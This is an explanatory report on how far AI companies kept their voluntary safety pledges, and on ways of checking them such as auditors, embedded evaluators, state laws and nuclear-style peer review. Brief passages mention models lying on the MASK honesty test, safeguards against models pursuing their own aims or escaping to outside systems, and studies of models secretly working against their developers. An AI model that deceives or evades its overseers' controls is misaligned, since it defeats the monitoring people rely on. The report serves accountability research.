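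Google published the card 22 days after the release. According to TIME, the card had only a brief section on safety, and Google replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page version. The new version mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). But Google told TIME that it had given the institute access only after releasing the model.

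PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, bases its case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* on two of the Seoul commitments. In one, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model beforehand, and nobody has shown otherwise. PauseAI itself accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of this commitment.

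The other commitment is to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, if they do. The critics' case is stronger on this commitment. In April, Google did not answer direct questions about the institute's role, and it explained that role only in August, after the letter. The late model card is less clearly a breach, because the letter asked Google to commit to a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the original promise didn't contain one.

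### Disputes about what a promise covers

Google did not deny that its report came after the release, but argued that an "experimental" release was different. Other companies have defended themselves similarly.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many tests. This argument is consistent with the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier.

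xAI's case is less favourable to the company. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had not released the details. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

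xAI had also missed the Seoul deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders and that the more complete version came six months late. That version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, set numerical limits for some risks, which few companies had done. One limit barred xAI from deploying a model that lied in more than half of its answers on a test called MASK.

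A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

Gallagher's article draws on the work of The Midas Project, which tracks broken promises and so has little reason to record kept ones. The article describes two more cases from February 2026. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having high cybersecurity capability. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models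 that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators who examined the wording, did not find it ambiguous.

In the same month, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its evaluation of the older model applied, and then that it had run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

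In these cases the companies interpreted their own promises, and no independent body could overrule them. Each company chose the reading that let it release its model. An honest company may well misjudge an unclear sentence, but at least OpenAI and xAI had written the sentences themselves.

### Conduct under the EU code

For now, much less is publicly known about compliance with the EU code than with the Seoul commitments, but the code should eventually provide a better record because a regulator can examine what companies do. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models until August 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no known public finding that a signatory had broken its commitments.

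Signatories also give much of their documentation to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public. For instance, providers of the most advanced models must report to the Office how they intend each model to behave. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all signed the code, but the Future of Life Institute found detailed public descriptions only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Mistral may still have met the requirement in their reports to the Office.

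The code's rules on accidents are more specific. Signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Anthropic has a written procedure for this that covers both the EU's rules and California's. The institute's summary of OpenAI's survey answers records no written requirement to notify any outside body.

If that answer is complete, it is hard to reconcile with the code OpenAI signed. OpenAI may have understood the question to be about its voluntary policies, or may cover its legal duties in another document, since it had published an account of how its practices fit the new laws. The answer doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to report an incident, but the AI Office could resolve the discrepancy by asking OpenAI.

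Whether a company signed the code was a poor predictor of its overall result in the institute's index. Mistral signed all three chapters and finished last of nine companies. xAI signed the safety chapter and also received an F. Meta refused to sign, but rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. The index covers many things that the code doesn't, such as military use, so it doesn't measure compliance with the code. The results do suggest that Meta's refusal gave little indication of how much safety work it would do.

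Gallagher is also concerned about how companies divide their promises between legal and voluntary commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law instead of submitting its more detailed safety framework. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's most specific promises therefore remained in its voluntary framework, which regulators can't enforce. A company's lawyers would probably advise this, since any extra promise in a legal document can lead to a fine.

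### Which promises companies kept

The table compares some of the promises with the companies' own interest in keeping them. The figures for the White House commitments count companies that published adequate evidence.

| Promise | Record | The company's own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Strong, because it advertises the product |
| Say what models should not be used for | 15 of 16 | Strong, because it may reduce liability |
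| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | Moderate, because the absence is easy to notice |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 8 of 16, some only in part | Moderate, because it finds faults but also publicises them |
| Protect model weights | 5 or 6 of 16, most only in part | Strong, but publishing evidence may help thieves |
| Share information on dangers with governments | 2 of 16 | Weak |
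| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Weak |

Keeping the promises at the top of the table would have been good business even without the commitments. Wang and colleagues observe that the market clearly encourages companies to report what their models can do. At the bottom of the table, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the American government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

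Self-interest explains only part of the pattern. Companies have strong reasons to protect their weights, so the low score for weight security probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. Secrecy can't explain the low score for rewarding people who report problems, because companies have to publicize a reward to get reports. The five companies that published frameworks just before the Paris summit were keeping a promise that had little direct commercial value, but it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had met it.

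Private promises between companies are harder to assess. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information under their 2025 agreement. The Forum did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

The most demanding promise is the Seoul commitment to hold back a model whose risks a company can't keep below its own limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Some of the revised commitments depend on what competitors do. These companies may never have released a model in clear breach of their own limits, because they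 can rewrite the limits instead.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is the main evidence to the contrary. But OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, so even this case doesn't show whether a company would obey a written limit it had come to consider outdated.

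## How compliance could be checked

In the disputes over Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.3-Codex, each company decided for itself whether it had kept its promise. Outsiders could do more of the checking if companies wrote clearer promises and shared the evidence with them.

### What a checkable promise needs

An outsider can check a promise if it includes a specific duty, a deadline, a definition of what counts as evidence, access to that evidence and a consequence for failure. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had the first four. Companies were to publish by the Paris summit, and the evidence was the document itself, which anyone could look for online. The promise had no consequence for failure, and six of the twenty companies published nothing.

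The 2023 promise to protect model weights set a duty but no way to check it. A checkable version might allow no more than 50 named employees to copy the weights of the company's best model from 1 March. An outside auditor would compare the access log with the list of names every three months. If anyone else had copied the weights, the company would have to tell a regulator within ten days. This would leave little room for argument about whether the company had kept its promise. However, the company could keep it and still neglect a danger it doesn't cover, such as a hacker using a listed employee's password.

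After scoring the White House signatories, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to policymakers:

- **Make commitments precise.** Each should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- **Target them.** A convener should write commitments for particular companies, or for one layer of the supply chain, such as the companies that train models or those that build products on them.
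- **Let the public verify them.** Six months after signing, for example, each company could report what it had done about each commitment.

The hope was that companies' reports would also show whether the pledge had changed what they did. But each company would be describing its own motives, so a record of its practices on the day it signed would be better evidence.

Precision is hardest to achieve for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of auditing was premature. Companies don't yet make standard, checkable claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers also have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test but not that a model that passes it is safe.

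### The deadlines for the 2026 accord

In the September accord, the six signatories promised an independent outside auditor but gave no date. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| What each company will do | By |
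|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name and its roadmap, and a company without them will have missed a deadline. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

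The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own advice. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported, in which case they would have to review compliance largely on the company's own evidence. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold those meetings.

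It is unclear who in government will follow up. The task force began 120 days of work on 15 October, due to end in mid-February. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that would cover "model control and accountability". The advisers could use that study to propose a date for the first audits.

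### Five questions about the auditor

The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor paid 5 million a year that hopes to keep the contract for another five years could lose 25 million by writing a harsh report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI companies could likewise pay into a fund and let somebody else assign the auditors.

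The accord doesn't specify what access the auditor has, and an audit depends heavily on who picks the evidence. If a company's models break a safety rule in 1% of 10,000 internal test runs, an auditor who reads 300 runs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the company picks the 300 runs, the chance may be zero.

Under the accord, the audit covers the company's controls, while the December statement refers more loosely to monitoring "model safety". An auditor assessing a control meant to stop models from reaching outside computer systems could check that the company has a written policy or that engineers respond to the control's alarms. To show that the control works, though, the auditor would have to tell a model to break out and check that the control stops it.

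An auditor who checks too little or trusts the company too much can miss a serious failure. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside assessor of its privacy practices. The accounting firm it chose, PwC, reported that Facebook's controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on Facebook users.

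Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. For the public to learn anything, the auditor would need the right to publish its conclusion in its own words, with the company allowed to remove only the kinds of detail agreed in advance.

The accord lets the board decide what happens after a failure. A stricter rule would give the company 60 days to repair a fault. After that, the auditor would inform the task force, and the company could not release a stronger model until the auditor had confirmed the repair. Without a penalty like this, a careless company has little to lose by signing, as in the example in the section on cheap talk.

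The accord allows a signatory to settle all five points in a short announcement, although it requires almost none of the steps involved. The company could accept an auditor from a common pool, let the auditor draw its own samples, ask it to attack the controls as well as read about them, promise publication by 30 June 2027 and adopt the 60-day rule.

### Ways of checking

An auditor is only one source of evidence. The table compares the main ones.

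| Method | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-reports | The company knows the most | It chooses what to include |
| Outside scoring of public documents | The same questions for everyone, in a form others can repeat | Can't tell secrecy from neglect |
| Embedded evaluators | Can read internal files and question staff | The company grants the access and can redact the findings |
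| Government testing | Can draw on classified knowledge | Tests models more than company conduct, and results often stay secret |
| Whistleblowers | Know of problems nobody thought to ask about | Risk their careers, and may be hard to corroborate |

A company's report on its own risks can contain too little evidence to support its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating its research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

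In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

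Government testers can check things that no private auditor can, such as whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is classified. But testing a finished model reveals little about whether the company's board reads its auditor's reports. In the United States, government testing also depends largely on agreements with companies.

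Whistleblowers can report what happens between inspections. California's SB 53 protects only employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, if they report a grave danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee who goes to a newspaper instead may not be protected. Large developers must also give staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblowing rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

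### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest method is to put outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms at OpenAI. The table applies the five questions to METR's arrangement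 with Anthropic and Transluce's with OpenAI.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No payment from Anthropic for the first assessment, but free use of its models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What access? | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
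| What scope? | Risk assessments, starting with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Who may publish? | METR, though Anthropic can redact non-public information | Transluce, though OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |
| What follows a failure? | No announced consequence | The full findings go to a board committee; no announced consequence |

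METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and had held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

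Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have a fair idea of how much of the support for its conclusions is missing.

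METR was also willing to contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders who read only Anthropic's report could not have known that a well-informed reviewer doubted it on this point.

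Critics question METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and doesn't need Anthropic's money, which answers part of the criticism. But this funding doesn't prevent Anthropic from ending METR's oversight, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

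Anthropic also plans to have the consulting firm Accenture evaluate its models. Both expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

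OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

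Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably discourage an employee with something embarrassing to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

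By early December, Apollo was complaining that its access was too limited for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does, but that it falls short of Altman's September promise. Altman had promised a particular level of access, so critics could check the programme's terms against that promise. Under the accord, OpenAI had committed only to an independent auditor or evaluator, which almost any respectable arrangement would provide.

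### Confirming what must stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. A description of the alarms protecting a model's weights would help someone steal them, and a full account of how a model assisted with a dangerous virus would help a terrorist. Details of training methods and computing power are valuable to competitors and may help a less careful one catch up.

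A checker can often confirm the relevant fact without publishing the rest of the evidence. In the 50-employee example, the auditor could read the log on the company's premises and publish one sentence saying that on a given date no one outside the list had copied the weights. That sentence wouldn't reveal the names on the list or where the company keeps the file. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it read unredacted documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees, then tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

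A company can also prove that it hasn't rewritten a secret document. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single comma would produce a different string. An auditor who reads the document a year later can repeat the calculation and confirm that it is the original. This would be useful for internal risk limits, which companies have tended to revise as their models approach those limits.

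Even with these checks, the public still has to trust the checker and watch what the company redacts. Anthropic had a serious reason for its redactions in November, but a company could give the same reason for removing something merely embarrassing. One safeguard is to send the full text to somebody with authority, as Transluce will do with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would be a stronger recipient, since a board has its own reasons to avoid a scandal. SB 53 lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

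### When the law backs a promise

Several laws can apply to what a company says or publishes after it signs a pledge. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Grounds for action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Deceiving consumers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Failing to follow a published safety framework, or making false statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
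| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar failures, including late reports of incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Breaking the Act's duties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. That covers a false claim that a chatbot has passed an outside safety audit, if customers relied on the claim. It may not cover a broken promise about the security of unreleased models, which few subscribers think about when they pay. The first case against a company usually ends in an order, and large penalties come later if the company disobeys it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking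 its 2012 settlement. The agency is not known to have brought a case over a joint AI safety pledge. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, so he is well placed to notice if a signatory makes a false claim about them.

SB 53 comes closest to giving a voluntary promise legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so California's attorney general can enforce limits the company chose for itself. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI broke both the law and its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. The attorney general is not known to have sued a company under the law so far. The maximum fine is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the publicity of a case might hurt them more.

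New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires an outside audit, so a company that hires an auditor for the accord goes beyond both laws. A false statement about the auditor's work could still violate them.

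The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Office enforces the Act, not the code, so it can't fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in the code. But the signatory would lose its easiest way to prove it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

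When promises are legally binding, a company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague ones. SB 53 and the AI Act restrict how vague companies can be by specifying which subjects their documents must cover, but they let companies set many of the actual limits.

### How nuclear companies policed one another

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of competitors checking one another successfully. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors realised that an accident at the worst plant could close every plant. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of them joined.

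About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work, read records and can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but it has shown chief executives how their plants compare, at a meeting they all attended. Executives who could ignore a written report found it much harder to ignore being at the bottom of a list in front of people they had known for years.

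Besides embarrassment, reactor owners face financial and legal pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. If damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance, federal law requires all reactor owners to contribute, which can come to well over $100 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant, can see INPO's findings and can order a reactor to shut down.

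At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure became very effective only after the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its top executives left within months.

Safety improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same years. INPO's inspections also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and so did the regulator. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

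*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can serve an important function for AI too. AI companies already meet one of the conditions behind INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, because they share a reputation that one disaster could ruin. They also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though it is not known to grade its members in front of one another.

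Most of the other conditions are missing. No insurer is known to require AI companies to pass a peer inspection, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. The United States has no AI regulator with inspectors permanently on site. The EU has an AI regulator with real powers, but it has had them for only four months. AI companies have no accepted measure of safety as simple as counting unplanned shutdowns.

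Competition would be the hardest difference to remove. When the nuclear companies founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own territories, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks in another's control room without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a lot about its next model. Anthropic would resist that, and competition law might forbid it. AI companies would probably need to use inspectors who work for none of them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Those inspectors could still grade every company on the same scale and present the results to all the chief executives together.
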